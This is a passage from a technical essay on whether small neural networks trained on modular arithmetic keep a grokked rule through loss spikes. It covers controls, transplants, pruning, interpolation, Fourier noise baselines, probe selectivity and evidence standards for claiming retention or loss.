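Only shortening the steps for weights below the readout prevented the errors. This suggests that the continued movement of those weights caused the errors, but the evidence comes from only three runs. The changed and unchanged runs also did not enter the fork in exactly the same state, because tiny rounding differences had separated them after 2,000 to 3,000 updates, long before the fork.

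A researcher could also make relearning harder by training a fork from the loss peak on only a small part of the training set, chosen so that fresh networks don't generalise from it. If held-out accuracy still returns, the network has very likely kept something specific to the rule. The fork has to be short, because Varma and colleagues found that a grokked network goes back to memorising when training continues on a much smaller set.

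### Recovery time and its controls

For a recovery-time test, count the steps from the fork until held-out accuracy reaches, say, 90% and stays there for another 500 steps. The saving is:

saving = 1 − (steps for the spiked network) / (steps for the comparison network)

The answer depends heavily on the comparison, and three starting points are useful:

- A fresh network with new random weights shows how long it takes to learn everything from the beginning.
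- A weight-shuffled network has the spiked network's own weights, randomly reordered within each weight matrix. This keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, so it shows how much of the saving comes from the sizes alone. Adam's averages should be shuffled in the same order as the weights, unless the test resets them.
- A memorising-only network has fitted the same training pairs but never learned the rule. A checkpoint from early in training can serve, provided the refit and the algorithm measures find no rule in it.

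A network that memorised random answers is a poor substitute for the memorising-only control. It would have to unlearn those answers before it could learn the right ones, and this delay could make the spiked network look fast by comparison.

In an invented example, a spike takes grokked networks with p = 113 down to chance. Ten forks from the spike's peak, one in each of ten separately trained networks, need 3,000 steps on average to recover. The researcher matches the overall weight size of the spiked networks in the memorising-only networks, and checks that the memorising-only networks still fit the training pairs.

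| Starting point (invented numbers) | Average steps to 90% held-out accuracy | Saving of the spiked network |
|---|---|---|
| Spiked network | 3,000 | |
| Fresh network | 10,000 | 70% |
| Weight-shuffled network | 7,000 | 57% |
| Memorising-only network | 4,000 | 25% |

Most of the 70% saving doesn't depend on the rule. A network that never had the rule saves 6,000 of the same 7,000 steps because it has fitted the training set and has small weights. The rule's survival can therefore account for at most 1,000 steps, and even that is uncertain with ten pairs of networks. If the difference between each spiked network and its memorising partner has a standard deviation of 1,500 steps, the 95% interval for the average difference runs from about −70 to 2,070 steps. With 40 pairs and the same spread, it would run from about 520 to 1,480.

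The control won't always matter this much. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, memorising took only the first 1,400 of roughly 10,000 epochs, so a control that skipped that phase would still need about 8,600 epochs. A network that recovered from a spike in 3,000 epochs would need 65% fewer than that control.

If a spiked network reliably beats all three controls, something it gained by learning the rule survived the spike and helped it relearn. The test doesn't locate what survived or show that it could produce right answers at the peak. A useful embedding alone might be enough to give the network this advantage.

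### Moving one layer between checkpoints

Transplanting weights between checkpoints can locate the damage without any training. Suppose the network performs at chance when the loss peaks, but restoring the readout from before the spike brings held-out accuracy back to 99%. Then every layer below the readout still computes features that the old readout can use, and the damage was in the readout. This is stronger evidence of retention than a refit, because it involves no fitting. Similarly, if the peak network's embedding works when placed in the earlier network, the embedding is intact.

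A failed transplant is much harder to interpret, because two layers can change together so that each works only with the new version of the other. For example, if features 1 and 2 swap places and the readout's weights swap to match, the network's answers stay the same, but the old readout no longer fits the new features. A refit can find the new arrangement, so if the transplant fails but a refit succeeds, that suggests the features were rearranged.

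Another version moves a layer into a new network and then trains the whole network. To speed up grokking, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, trained a small network, moved its embedding into a larger one and trained the larger network on the same task. The delay between memorising and generalising almost disappeared for modular addition and multiplication.

This is useful as a test of retention because they also checked how the donor's performance affects the recipient's. They took embeddings from eight stages of the small network's training on modular addition, between epochs 100 and 2,000, and trained a larger network from each for 10,000 epochs. The better the donor generalised, the better the recipient did, and only donors that had grokked led to near-perfect accuracy with little delay. In another experiment, though, an embedding from a network with just 30% held-out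 accuracy was enough for an eight-layer transformer to generalise with little delay.

An embedding can help another network learn a rule without containing the rule itself. Xu and colleagues showed this with a task in which the answer is the product of two inputs, each 1 or −1, hidden among almost 80,000 weak noise inputs. A solution needs four directions, one for each combination of the two inputs. Their small network had three neurons, and they proved that no such network can exceed 75% accuracy. It still learned to pick out the two relevant inputs from the noise, though it could not combine them correctly. They then transferred its first layer to a wide network and proved that, under conditions that matched their experiments, a single training step leads to almost perfect accuracy.

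A researcher could transplant the embedding from the peak of a loss spike into a fresh network, and do the same in separate networks with embeddings from before the spike, from a memorising network and from random weights. If the network with the peak embedding learns faster than those with the memorising and random embeddings, the peak embedding has kept structure that helps with the task, though the rest of the learned rule could still be gone.

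### Pruning the memorising units

High held-out loss can also come from memorised patterns that override an intact rule. If particular neurons carry those patterns, removing those neurons should restore the correct answers.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, tested this idea in two-layer networks with 500 hidden neurons that learned addition modulo 97. The training set was half the table, and they replaced 35% of its labels with random ones. Without regularisation, the networks memorised the wrong labels and still answered nearly all held-out pairs correctly. To tell the neurons apart, they took the Fourier transform of each neuron's weights and computed the inverse participation ratio:

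IPR = Σ_k |u_k|⁴ / (Σ_k |u_k|²)²

Here u_k is the strength of component k. The ratio is 1/p if all p components are equally strong, and higher if a few dominate. Doshi and colleagues averaged it over each neuron's three weight vectors, two for the inputs and one for the output.

Removing neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest ratio, reduced accuracy on the wrongly labelled training pairs but left it high on held-out and correctly labelled pairs. Starting with the highest ratio reduced held-out accuracy, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. This is good evidence that separate groups of neurons carried the memorised labels and the rule.

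To run the same test at the peak of a spike, the researcher would remove the least periodic neurons and measure held-out accuracy. A large rise would mean that the remaining neurons already contained a working solution and that the removed ones were interfering with it. The ranking of neurons by periodicity has to come from the weights alone, because trying many sets of neurons and keeping the one with the best held-out score would be fitting to the held-out pairs. As a control, the researcher should separately remove the same number of randomly chosen neurons, since pruning makes the logits smaller, which could lower the loss by itself.

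Pruning can fail even when the rule is intact. Spikes may disturb all the neurons slightly, leaving no separate group to remove. Some networks keep their memorising neurons but suppress them. Doshi and colleagues found that in networks with batch normalisation, which gives each neuron an adjustable output strength, many neurons with low ratios remained but had little influence on the answers. Counting periodic neurons would underestimate how well such a network follows the rule.

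### Interpolating across the spike

Interpolation tests whether the networks before and after the spike are close variants of each other. If W₀ holds the weights before the spike and W₁ those after recovery, the researcher builds the networks

W(s) = (1 − s)W₀ + sW₁

for values of s from 0 to 1 and measures each one's held-out accuracy and loss without training it. If accuracy stays high all along the line, the two networks belong to one connected region of good solutions. That fits retention and makes replacement by an unrelated solution less likely.

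This is not direct evidence about the peak, because the straight line doesn't have to pass near it. The network could have lost the rule at the peak and then returned to almost the same weights, perhaps because a surviving embedding helped it recover. A second line, from W₀ to the peak weights, can show how the damage develops. If accuracy collapses within the first tenth of that line, a much smaller step in the same direction would also have broken the network's answers. Interpolating one layer at a time shows which layers are responsible.

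A drop in performance partway between two sets of weights doesn't prove that the solutions differ. For example, a network with two neurons can compute x as max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0). The first neuron has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1. If the neurons swap places, the network still computes x, but halfway between the original and swapped weights, all four weights are zero, so the output is zero for every x.

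Neurons are unlikely to swap places in a few hundred ordinary steps, but they can change in other ways that have the same effect. A useful comparison is a pair of checkpoints from a calm part of the same run, as far apart in weight space as the pair on either side of the spike. If loss stays flat along the line between the calm checkpoints but not along the line across the spike, then the spike changed the solution or its arrangement in a way that ordinary training did not. If the task has key frequencies, comparing them before and after the spike can help show which of the two changed.

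## Separating retained structure from noise

The measurements that suggest survival, such as matching frequencies, a successful refit and a fast recovery, also return some value for a network that never learned the rule. In 2009, neuroscientists illustrated the problem by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar errors in research on neural networks. In its example, a simple readout of features from a language model with entirely random weights had some success at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

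Correcting for the number of comparisons removes false positives like the brain activity that fMRI appeared to show in a dead salmon. In harder cases, an effect is well above chance but no larger than in a randomised network. A measurement taken at the peak of a loss spike is therefore evidence of retained structure only if it exceeds the same measurement on a randomised network, which can be much higher than chance.

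### Five baselines and the errors they catch

| Baseline | How to build it | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Use the same architecture with new random weights | The architecture or input format produces the signal |
| Shuffled weights | Reorder the network's own weights within each matrix | The size of the weights produces the signal |
| Permuted labels | Reassign the training answers at random, then refit the readout | Held-out answers have leaked into the fit |
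| Memorising-only network | Fit the same training pairs without the rule, at a similar weight norm | Fitting the training set produces the signal |
| Repeated seeds | Train several independent networks | One run was unusual |

Testing an untrained network shows what structure exists before any learning. Manir and Rupa's simpler networks begin by adding the embeddings of a and b, so (3, 5) and (5, 3) have identical features whatever the weights. A refit can therefore answer some held-out pairs correctly by memorising their mirror images. This probably explains why held-out accuracy in one of their runs stayed at about 19.9% before grokking. They call this near chance, but chance is about 1%. Their training set was 20% of the table, so about 20% of the held-out pairs had a mirror image in it, and a network that had only memorised the training set would score about 20%.

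Shuffled weights are most useful for measures that depend on weight size, such as the undivided score that Chryseis Liu tested. If a spike makes the weights larger, the scores of shuffled copies spread out, so a value that is high only because the weights are large no longer stands out from them.

With permuted labels, a refit should get about 1/p of the held-out pairs right, which is under 1% for p = 113. A clearly higher score means there is a leak or a scoring mistake. The refit's accuracy on the permuted training pairs is also worth recording because it shows how much the readout can memorise.

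The memorising-only network is the hardest control to build. One option is to train with very little weight decay. Manir and Rupa trained three four-layer networks at their lowest weight decay setting, and all three memorised without generalising within 400,000 steps. But in similar networks that did grok, the typical weight shrank about tenfold before generalisation, so a control trained this way would probably have much larger weights than the grokked network. Seeds that fail to grok under the original settings are a closer match. Manir and Rupa had one such seed among their five two-layer networks and two among their five eight-layer networks.

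Such a control may contain the rule even if its held-out accuracy is low. In three runs that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan examined closely, with p = 31, 61 and 101, every frequency in the hidden layer already carried information that worked on unseen pairs while held-out accuracy was still below 5%. The networks took another 700 to 1,800 updates to reach 50%. A control from that earlier stage would have contained much of the rule, so comparing the spiked network with it would have hidden real retention.

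Repeating an experiment with different seeds also guards against mistaking chance differences between runs for real effects. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 weights on small modular-arithmetic tasks. Single runs suggested that changing the number of processor threads could decide whether a network grokked. In 300 paired comparisons, this change flipped the outcome 49 times but did not detectably alter the overall rate of grokking. Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points between groups of ten seeds as noise.

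Pairing each spiked network with its own control makes better use of the seeds. If the measure had nothing to do with the rule, each spiked network would beat its control about half the time. With ten pairs, the spiked networks would win nine or more comparisons by chance in about 1% of experiments, and eight or more in 5.5%.

### How much Fourier concentration noise produces

Even in random data, the five strongest frequencies hold more than an average share of the power, because the researcher picks them for their strength. An above-average share in a network's five strongest frequencies therefore does not by itself show that the network uses the Fourier algorithm.

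Take one random number for each value of a from 0 to 112. Together, these 113 numbers form one random direction, like a single column of an untrained embedding. The power at each of the 56 nonzero frequencies is the squared strength of its cosine part plus that of its sine part. If the numbers are independent and normally distributed, the 56 shares of the total power behave like the pieces of a stick broken at 55 random points. On average, the k-th largest share is:

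(1/56) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/56)

This gives 8.2% for the strongest frequency and 6.4%, 5.6%, 5.0% and 4.5% for the next four, so the top five hold about 30% of the power in pure noise. Five frequencies chosen in advance would hold only 5/56 of the power on average, or 8.9%.

A whole embedding's power spectrum is less noisy than a single column's, because each frequency's power is summed over many columns. With 128 random columns, the power varies by about 9% from one frequency to another, and the top five frequencies hold about 10% of the total power.

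| Random data, p = 113 | Top five, picked afterwards | Five fixed in advance | Standard deviation for the fixed five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 30% | 8.9% | 3.8 points |
| 128 columns | 10% | 8.9% | 0.3 points |

Suppose a network's old key frequencies hold 12% of the power at the peak of a spike. That share is less than one standard deviation above noise for a single direction, such as one neuron's output weights, but about nine standard deviations above noise for a 128-column embedding. Even the embedding result would show only that a trace of the old waves remained, which may be far too little for the network to add correctly.

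These baselines assume that the columns are independent, and in a trained network they usually aren't. An embedding that uses five frequencies needs only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each. Randomly shuffling its 113 vectors among the numbers would leave the five strongest frequencies with roughly 14%. Shuffling the vectors of the actual peak embedding gives a better baseline than the formula because it changes only which number has which vector.

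The concentrations in Manir and Rupa's networks are far above any of these values, at about 75% in the two simpler networks and 98.5% in the transformer. Noise would give about 11% in their case, because p = 97 gives 48 nonzero frequencies and their embeddings should have 512 columns.

The transformer's figure is not quite comparable because its five frequencies include frequency 0, which is the average embedding. If the average of every column in a random embedding were three times the column's standard deviation, frequency 0 alone would hold 90% of the power. Subtracting the average embedding first avoids this problem. The transformer grokked and its embeddings form a circular pattern, so its periodic structure is probably real, but the figure overstates how concentrated that structure is.

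Each figure also comes from a single seed. Manir and Rupa take the two simpler networks' shared frequencies, 6 and 21, as a sign of a common solution. Two sets of five frequencies drawn at random from 48 would have at least two in common 7.7% of the time. Both networks used the same seed, so they may have started from the same random embedding, which could have favoured the same frequencies.

### Signs of the rule in networks that never generalise

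Some structure associated with grokking appears in networks that never grok. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, without weight decay. It grokked with a random split. They then changed only the split, so that (a,b) and (b,a) always went into the same partition. Over ten runs of 150,000 epochs, with different seeds and splits, held-out accuracy stayed low and held-out loss did not fall. (They call this "anti-grokking", a term that other researchers use for a late collapse.)

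Slingshots still appeared in this set-up. Some frequencies in the neuron-logit map were stronger than others, though the concentration was much weaker than in the grokked network. Tian and colleagues point out that someone tracking these frequencies would have seen slight progress towards grokking, although held-out accuracy had not improved. They plotted the concentration but did not compare it with a noise baseline, so the concentration could be due to chance, a by-product of memorising or part of an unfinished rule.

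The failure probably happened because the training set contained fewer different sums. If (a,b) and (b,a) count as one sum, a random half of the table covers about 75% of them, while the symmetric half covers only 50%. When Tian and colleagues kept only some mirror images together, grokking clearly returned with 60% of them together (covering 68% of the sums), but not with 70% together (covering 65%).

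Symmetric splits don't always prevent generalisation. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained on 55% of the table modulo 61 with a symmetric split, and held-out accuracy still rose. Even in Tian and colleagues' set-up, ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true grokking rate of up to about 28%. A researcher would have to check that each network had not generalised. Networks that hadn't would make unusually good controls for slingshots, because they go through the same kind of spike, with the same optimiser and amount of training data, but have no rule to lose.

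A similar problem affects measures of how tightly the features cluster by answer. At the end of training, a classifier's features for examples with the same answer often shrink to nearly a single point, which is called neural collapse. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, measured it in a two-layer transformer as it grokked modular arithmetic. For every pair of answers, their measure divides the scatter within the two clusters by the squared distance between their centres, so lower values mean tighter clusters. Averaged over three seeds, the measure was already falling while the network memorised, then fell sharply when the network began to generalise.

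Tight clusters at the peak of a spike could therefore mean only that the network still remembers its training examples. Loose clusters wouldn't prove that the rule is gone, because when Han and colleagues trained an image classifier with a penalty on tight clusters, the clustering largely disappeared but accuracy on new images was no worse.

The measure may improve early partly because it uses training examples. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, computed a similar ratio on held-out pairs only, inverted so that higher values mean better separation. In eight networks that learned multiplication modulo 97, the ratio rose above 2.5 times its step-3,000 value before held-out accuracy passed 95%, with a lead of 500 to 1,300 steps. Accuracy may already have been rising when the ratio crossed that threshold, so the true lead could be shorter.

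A random split of multiplication pairs leaves many mirror images of training pairs in the held-out set (b × a where a × b was in training). Memorisation can therefore affect the held-out version of the ratio, although Golwala describes it as immune. Keeping mirror images on the same side of the split would remove this overlap, and comparing the ratio with that of a network that has only memorised would show how large a ratio memorisation alone produces.

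### Readouts that learn the task themselves

A refitted readout is one kind of probe, a small model that researchers train to read information from a network's features. But a powerful probe may do the task itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for whether a probe's accuracy reflects structure in the features or memorisation by the probe. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from a language model's features. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which the probe could do only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on parts of speech minus the accuracy on the control task.

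| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer did equally well on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could do almost as well on meaningless labels. Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on meaningless labels, can also change which features look better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the model's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise. Accuracy alone could mislead in the same way when a researcher compares features from before a loss spike with those at its peak.

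Their control task doesn't carry over directly to modular addition. Words occur many times in a text, but each pair (a,b) occurs only once, so no probe could predict random labels for held-out pairs. A better control is to pick a random reordering π of the numbers from 0 to p − 1 and refit the readout to predict π(a) + π(b) modulo p. This task is exactly as hard as ordinary addition for a probe that uses only the identities of a and b, but a network trained on ordinary addition should have no features for it.

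If the refit gets 95% of held-out pairs right for a + b and 2% for the reordered sum, the features contain something specific to the ordinary sum. If it gets 95% for both, the probe itself is computing the sums. Simple reorderings such as π(a) = 3a + 1 don't work as controls, because the reordered sum is then 3(a + b) + 2, which just relabels the ordinary sum.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks, which give words random labels, may be too trivial to resemble a real language task, since a lookup table with no learned weights can solve them for every word in the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used a randomised model, so it depends on the features as well as on the probe. A change in selectivity during a spike could therefore come from a change in control accuracy.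 Reporting the accuracies on both the real and control tasks, not just their difference, makes this visible.

### Choosing results after seeing the data

Choosing the best checkpoint can create an apparent result from noise, just as choosing the five strongest frequencies can. With p = 31 and 193 held-out pairs, a refit that guesses at random gets about 6 right, or 3.2%. The best of 100 independent checkpoints would typically get about 13 right, or 6.7%. Reporting only that checkpoint would make the refit seem to do twice as well as chance.

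It is best to fix the choice in advance, for example by committing to the checkpoint with the highest training loss, the old key frequencies and one setting of the refit. If some tuning is unavoidable, it should be done on separate runs. Golwala chose the threshold of 2.5 on a seed reserved for that purpose, then used it in every experiment.

When the choice is part of the method, every baseline must go through it too. If the researcher takes the best of 56 frequencies at 100 checkpoints of the spiked network, each control network needs the same search. The comparison is then between best values, and a simple formula converts it into a probability:

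P = (1 + number of baseline values at least as high) / (1 + number of baselines)

If all 20 baselines have lower values than the spiked network, the p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Reaching 1% requires 99 baselines, all of them lower. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that such tests can take little compute, because many baselines need no retraining. This is true of shuffled weights and permuted labels, but memorising-only networks have to be trained.

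Large numbers of checkpoints can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their weights, so their measurements are close to repeats of one another. If each measurement has a correlation of ρ with the next, and the correlation fades at a constant rate, n checkpoints carry about as much information about the average as

n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. For 200 checkpoints and ρ = 0.98, that is about two. A curve that stays above the baseline for 200 steps may therefore be a single lucky measurement. The number of independent training runs is the right sample size, however many checkpoints each run has. Forks from one saved state don't count as independent runs either, because they all start with the same solution.

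### When a test finds nothing

A test can also miss a rule that is still there. *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (2026) describes a linear readout trained to compute a − b modulo 97 from Fourier waves, including the one wave that determines the answer. With about 3,250 waves and 3,763 training pairs (about 0.86 waves per pair), held-out accuracy peaked at 50.6%. With about 1.7 waves per pair, it peaked at 6.6%, although the right wave was still among the features.

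The other waves are uncorrelated with the answer over the whole table, but in a limited training set some correlate with it by chance, and the readout relies on them. If a refit fails at the peak of a loss spike, it therefore helps to repeat it with fewer features or a stronger penalty, as long as the baselines are refit the same way.

Fourier concentration can also miss a working rule. The wide networks of He and colleagues solved addition with neurons spread over all the frequencies, so the top five would stand out much less. Ootani's small transformer generalised without arranging its number embeddings on a clean circle. Removing a key frequency can also have little effect if another part of the network does the same job, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes as a general weakness of such tests. Low selectivity is equally inconclusive because, according to *Understanding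 AI from the Inside* (2026), one cannot then tell whether the probe used task-relevant structure.

A researcher can measure how much a test misses by running it on networks whose damage is known. For instance, they could take the network from just before the loss spike, remove two of its five key frequencies from the features, and add noise until the total disturbance is as large as at the peak. If the test detects the three remaining frequencies in 19 of 20 such networks, then finding nothing at the real peak is good evidence that less structure than that survived, but it is very weak evidence if the test detects them in only eight.

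This check needs several kinds of damage, because a test that can detect three clean frequencies might miss five weak ones, or a rule whose features have moved to different neurons.

### Minimum standards for retention and loss

Claims that a grokked solution survived need different evidence from claims that it was lost, because the main risk is mistaking noise for retained structure when claiming survival, and using a test too weak to detect the remaining structure when claiming loss. The numbers below are conventions, and a researcher could reasonably choose stricter ones.

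To claim that a network **retained** its solution through a period of high loss, a study should show all of the following:

1. The network had the solution beforehand, and the chosen measures described it well.
2. The researcher fixed the checkpoint, frequencies and refit settings before looking at the peak, or repeated every choice on the baselines.
3. At the peak, a direct measure of the algorithm and a refit or transplant both worked on held-out pairs whose mirror images were also held out. For tasks with no known algorithm, a refit and a transplant can serve together.
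4. Both results exceeded those of untrained, weight-shuffled and memorising-only networks, the last with a similar weight norm. The refit also did much better on the real task than on a control task.
5. The result held in at least nine of ten independently trained networks, each paired with its own memorising-only control.

A fast recovery can support the claim that the solution survived, but it can't replace measurements taken at peak loss. If the results are above every baseline but clearly below their earlier values, they indicate that the solution was partly damaged.

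To claim that a network **lost** its solution, a study should show that:

1. The direct measure and the refit both fell to the level of the memorising-only networks. The 95% interval should also rule out more than a tenth of the earlier advantage over those networks.
2. The same tests found deliberately weakened versions of the solution at least 90% of the time, and the study states how weak those versions were.
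3. A search for other frequencies and algorithms found no replacement, using measures that suit the task.
4. The network relearned the rule no faster than the memorising-only controls, within a margin that the researcher set in advance.
5. The result held across at least ten independently trained networks.

A network can also meet neither standard. For example, the refit might fail at the peak when the study has not tested how weak a solution the refit can detect. The spike may then have destroyed the rule or only hidden it, so the study should report the outcome as undetermined.

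## What short loss spikes did to the learned rule

Most experiments on loss spikes compare a network's accuracy before and after the spike but don't measure the rule at the peak, so they don't meet the standards for showing that the rule was retained or lost. They can still exclude some of the four outcomes, and they give some idea of how much a spike disturbs a network that has learned part or all of a rule.

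### Accuracy that rises with each spike

The most striking evidence that the learned rule survives loss spikes comes from modular division. Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97, using Adam without weight decay. The network went through a series of slingshots. Although the large update at a spike made its predictions almost random, held-out accuracy rose with each slingshot and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps.

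The network was more accurate after each spike than before it. This rules out permanent loss, because a network that had lost its partial rule for good could not have kept improving. It also rules out the simplest form of retention, in which the solution is hidden during the spike and returns unchanged. The old solution may have survived and improved, or the spike may have damaged or erased it, after which the network built a better one.

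The run is limited as evidence in other ways. It used a single random seed, and the published settings list 100,000 training steps, while the text gives 500,000. The network reached perfect held-out accuracy only at the end, so most of the spikes occurred before it had fully learned the rule.

A rough calculation suggests that the damage at a spike went beyond the readout. Suppose Adam's gradients have been negligible for a long time and one of them suddenly becomes large. The next step for that weight is then at most α(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), which is 0.0032 with the settings for this run. The readout has 128 weights for each answer, and Liu and colleagues report that feature vectors in their experiments grew to a length of about 100. A single update to the readout can therefore change the gap between two logits by at most

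2 × 0.0032 × √128 × 100 ≈ 7.2

But a slingshot begins when the right answer's lead on some training pairs drops just below 16, while other pairs still have larger leads. One readout update is too small to overturn those answers, so either the layers below the readout also changed or the damage built up over several updates.

The recovery after a spike also points to the lower layers. Liu and colleagues found that the average feature vector and the logits quickly shrank back to their earlier size, while the weight norms stayed roughly the same. They hypothesize, but did not test, that training gradually aligns the lower layers with patterns in the inputs and that the large update disrupts this alignment. If they are right, restoring the old readout at the peak would not recover the answers, and refitting the readout would be the better test.

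### What accuracy between spikes leaves open

Suppose held-out accuracy is 60% before a spike, 1% at the peak and 70% later. The features that produced the 60% accuracy may have survived the spike and then improved, or the network may have lost them and relearned enough to reach 70%. Both histories fit the accuracy curve, including the 1% at the peak.

A network may recover quickly after a spike even if most of the rule was lost. Suppose it took 300,000 steps to reach 60% the first time and regains it within 5,000 after a spike. Prieto and colleagues found that rounding can stall learning, so a network without weight decay may learn mainly in the short periods after spikes. The first 300,000 steps could then contain only a few thousand in which it made much progress, and a recovery in 5,000 steps would not be unusually fast. A fair comparison would count only the steps during which most training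 examples still have a nonzero loss, and would include a control network that has only memorised the training examples.

A researcher who has saved the network's answers can also check which held-out pairs it got right before and after the spike. If the network kept its solution and improved it, it should get nearly all of the original 60% right again. If it built an unrelated solution with 70% accuracy, it would get only about 70% of those pairs right again by chance. Some pairs are easier than others for any network, so the proper baseline is the overlap between two networks trained independently on the same data split, with these two accuracies. An overlap well above that baseline would make replacement unlikely, but it wouldn't prove that the rule was present at the peak.

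Liu and colleagues recorded the size and direction of the average features, which help to explain the spike but do not show whether the network could still divide. Testing this would take little compute, since they report that each of their modular-arithmetic runs took about an hour on a graphics card. A researcher could continue several such runs beyond 100% held-out accuracy, wait for the next slingshot and save every step around it. They could then use the checkpoints to do a refit at the peak and, if the network turns out to use discrete logarithms, to compute a restricted loss in that basis.

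### Fourier structure during spikes

An informal study posted online, *Minor interpretability exploration #1*, tracked the learned structure more directly. It extended Nanda and colleagues' code to subtraction and multiplication, and to six activation functions, which determine how a neuron responds to its input. The researcher animated the Fourier frequencies, the neurons' activity and the attention patterns during training. When the loss spiked, these pictures changed temporarily.

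How much this matters depends on when the spikes occurred. With the SiLU activation function, the addition network had large spikes while its Fourier circuit was still forming, but SiLU networks grokked slightly earlier than networks with the standard ReLU. The spikes therefore probably didn't set the circuit back very far, though SiLU might speed up learning enough to hide the delay. Networks with SoLU activations and a normalisation layer had large spikes after cleanup, when the rule was already complete.

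The SoLU networks come closest to a direct test of how a spike affects a grokked rule. Their Fourier structure returned, which is evidence against permanent loss. If the same frequencies returned at similar strengths, that is also evidence against replacement. The temporary change fits partial damage followed by repair, but a brief change in the size of the weights could look much the same in an animation. The change is harder to explain if the spike affected only the readout, unless the readout itself produced the change seen in the animation.

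The evidence is visual, however. The post gives no measurements from the peaks and doesn't state how many epochs separate the frames, so the whole circuit could have collapsed briefly between two of them. The frequencies also explained the SoLU networks' neurons poorly, so the animations may have missed much of what these networks relied on. The researcher reported that repeated runs gave very consistent results, but did not say how many runs there were.

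We can learn even less from the multiplication networks. Their frequencies became uniform during cleanup, as in Furuta and colleagues' multiplication networks, and the researcher concluded that the networks did not use a Fourier algorithm. But the animations used the ordinary basis, which can hide a rule based on discrete logarithms, so they could also have hidden a spike's effect on such a rule.

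Researchers can easily overlook spikes when their plots skip epochs. The post's original training curves did this and joined the remaining points with lines, which made the SiLU runs look fairly calm. A reader noted in the comments that the code already produced a value for each of roughly 25,000 epochs and recommended plotting all of them. When the researcher did, very large spikes appeared in those runs.

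### Spikes that change the features

The changes in *Minor interpretability exploration #1* were temporary, but other work links spikes to lasting changes. In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski trained a model to predict a row of on/off cells, where each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The model was a tensor network, which processes the row by multiplying small matrices. It learned both how to represent a cell's surroundings and how to classify them.

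They measured how many directions the features effectively use. If σ_k is the share of the features' variance along the k-th main direction, the effective dimension is:

D = exp(−Σ_k σ_k ln σ_k)

Four equally strong directions give D = 4. If one of the four holds 70% of the variance and the others hold 10% each, D is about 2.6. Žunkovič and Ilievski found that D changed in abrupt steps that coincided with spikes in training loss.

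A lasting step in D is evidence that the spike reorganised the features, and it rules out the solution returning exactly as it was. It doesn't show whether the reorganised features still implement the same rule. Suppose a modular-addition network has five equally strong key frequencies, each using a cosine and a sine direction, so that D = 10. If it loses one frequency, D falls to 8. If it replaces all five with new ones, D returns to 10, so measuring D before and after wouldn't reveal the replacement.

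The effective dimension, D, can also drop sharply when the features lose none of their original directions. In a slingshot, the features of different examples move different distances along a common direction, which adds variance in that direction. If the ten original directions each have a variance of 1 and the common direction reaches a variance of 90, D falls from 10 to about 1.7, although the variance in the original ten is unchanged. A researcher using D during a slingshot would therefore have to remove the common direction first.

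Žunkovič and Ilievski also found that held-out error fell to zero at the grokking transition, then rose again and fluctuated. The fluctuations appeared as sharp increases in training loss and were more common with stronger regularisation. These results are averages over about 1,000 random starting points, so they weren't an accident of one run. A spike can therefore make a model that had reached zero held-out error give wrong answers on new examples.

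Errors of this kind show that the rule was not both intact and fully expressed in the model's output, but it may still have been intact inside the model. Recovery is weak evidence that the rule survived here too. With three cells that are each on or off, the rule has only eight cases, so the model might relearn it quickly even after losing it. Žunkovič and Ilievski suggest that one could use the effective dimension to decide whether to keep a model after a spike or go back to an earlier checkpoint. This is reasonable if the model is also tested on held-out examples.

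The shape of the loss surface gives another reason to expect reorganisation. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular addition and measured how the training loss curves in different directions around the current weights. The lowest curvature was usually close to zero, but it became negative during slingshots. Where the curvature is negative, the surface bends downwards on both sides, as at the top of a ridge, so the network could in principle descend into a different valley from the one it came from.

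They also plotted the loss along a straight line through the starting weights and the weights just after grokking. Training loss had two low points on this line, but held-out loss was low at only one of them. A large jump in the weights could therefore move a network from a memorising solution to a generalising one, or back again. The plot doesn't show that spikes make a network lose the generalising solution, because the network didn't follow this line during training.

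### Whether spikes help a network learn the rule

The effect of spikes on grokking is indirect evidence about whether a learned rule survives them. If each spike destroyed much of a forming rule, networks with fewer or smaller spikes should grok sooner. If networks learn the rule through spikes, damping the spikes should delay or prevent grokking.

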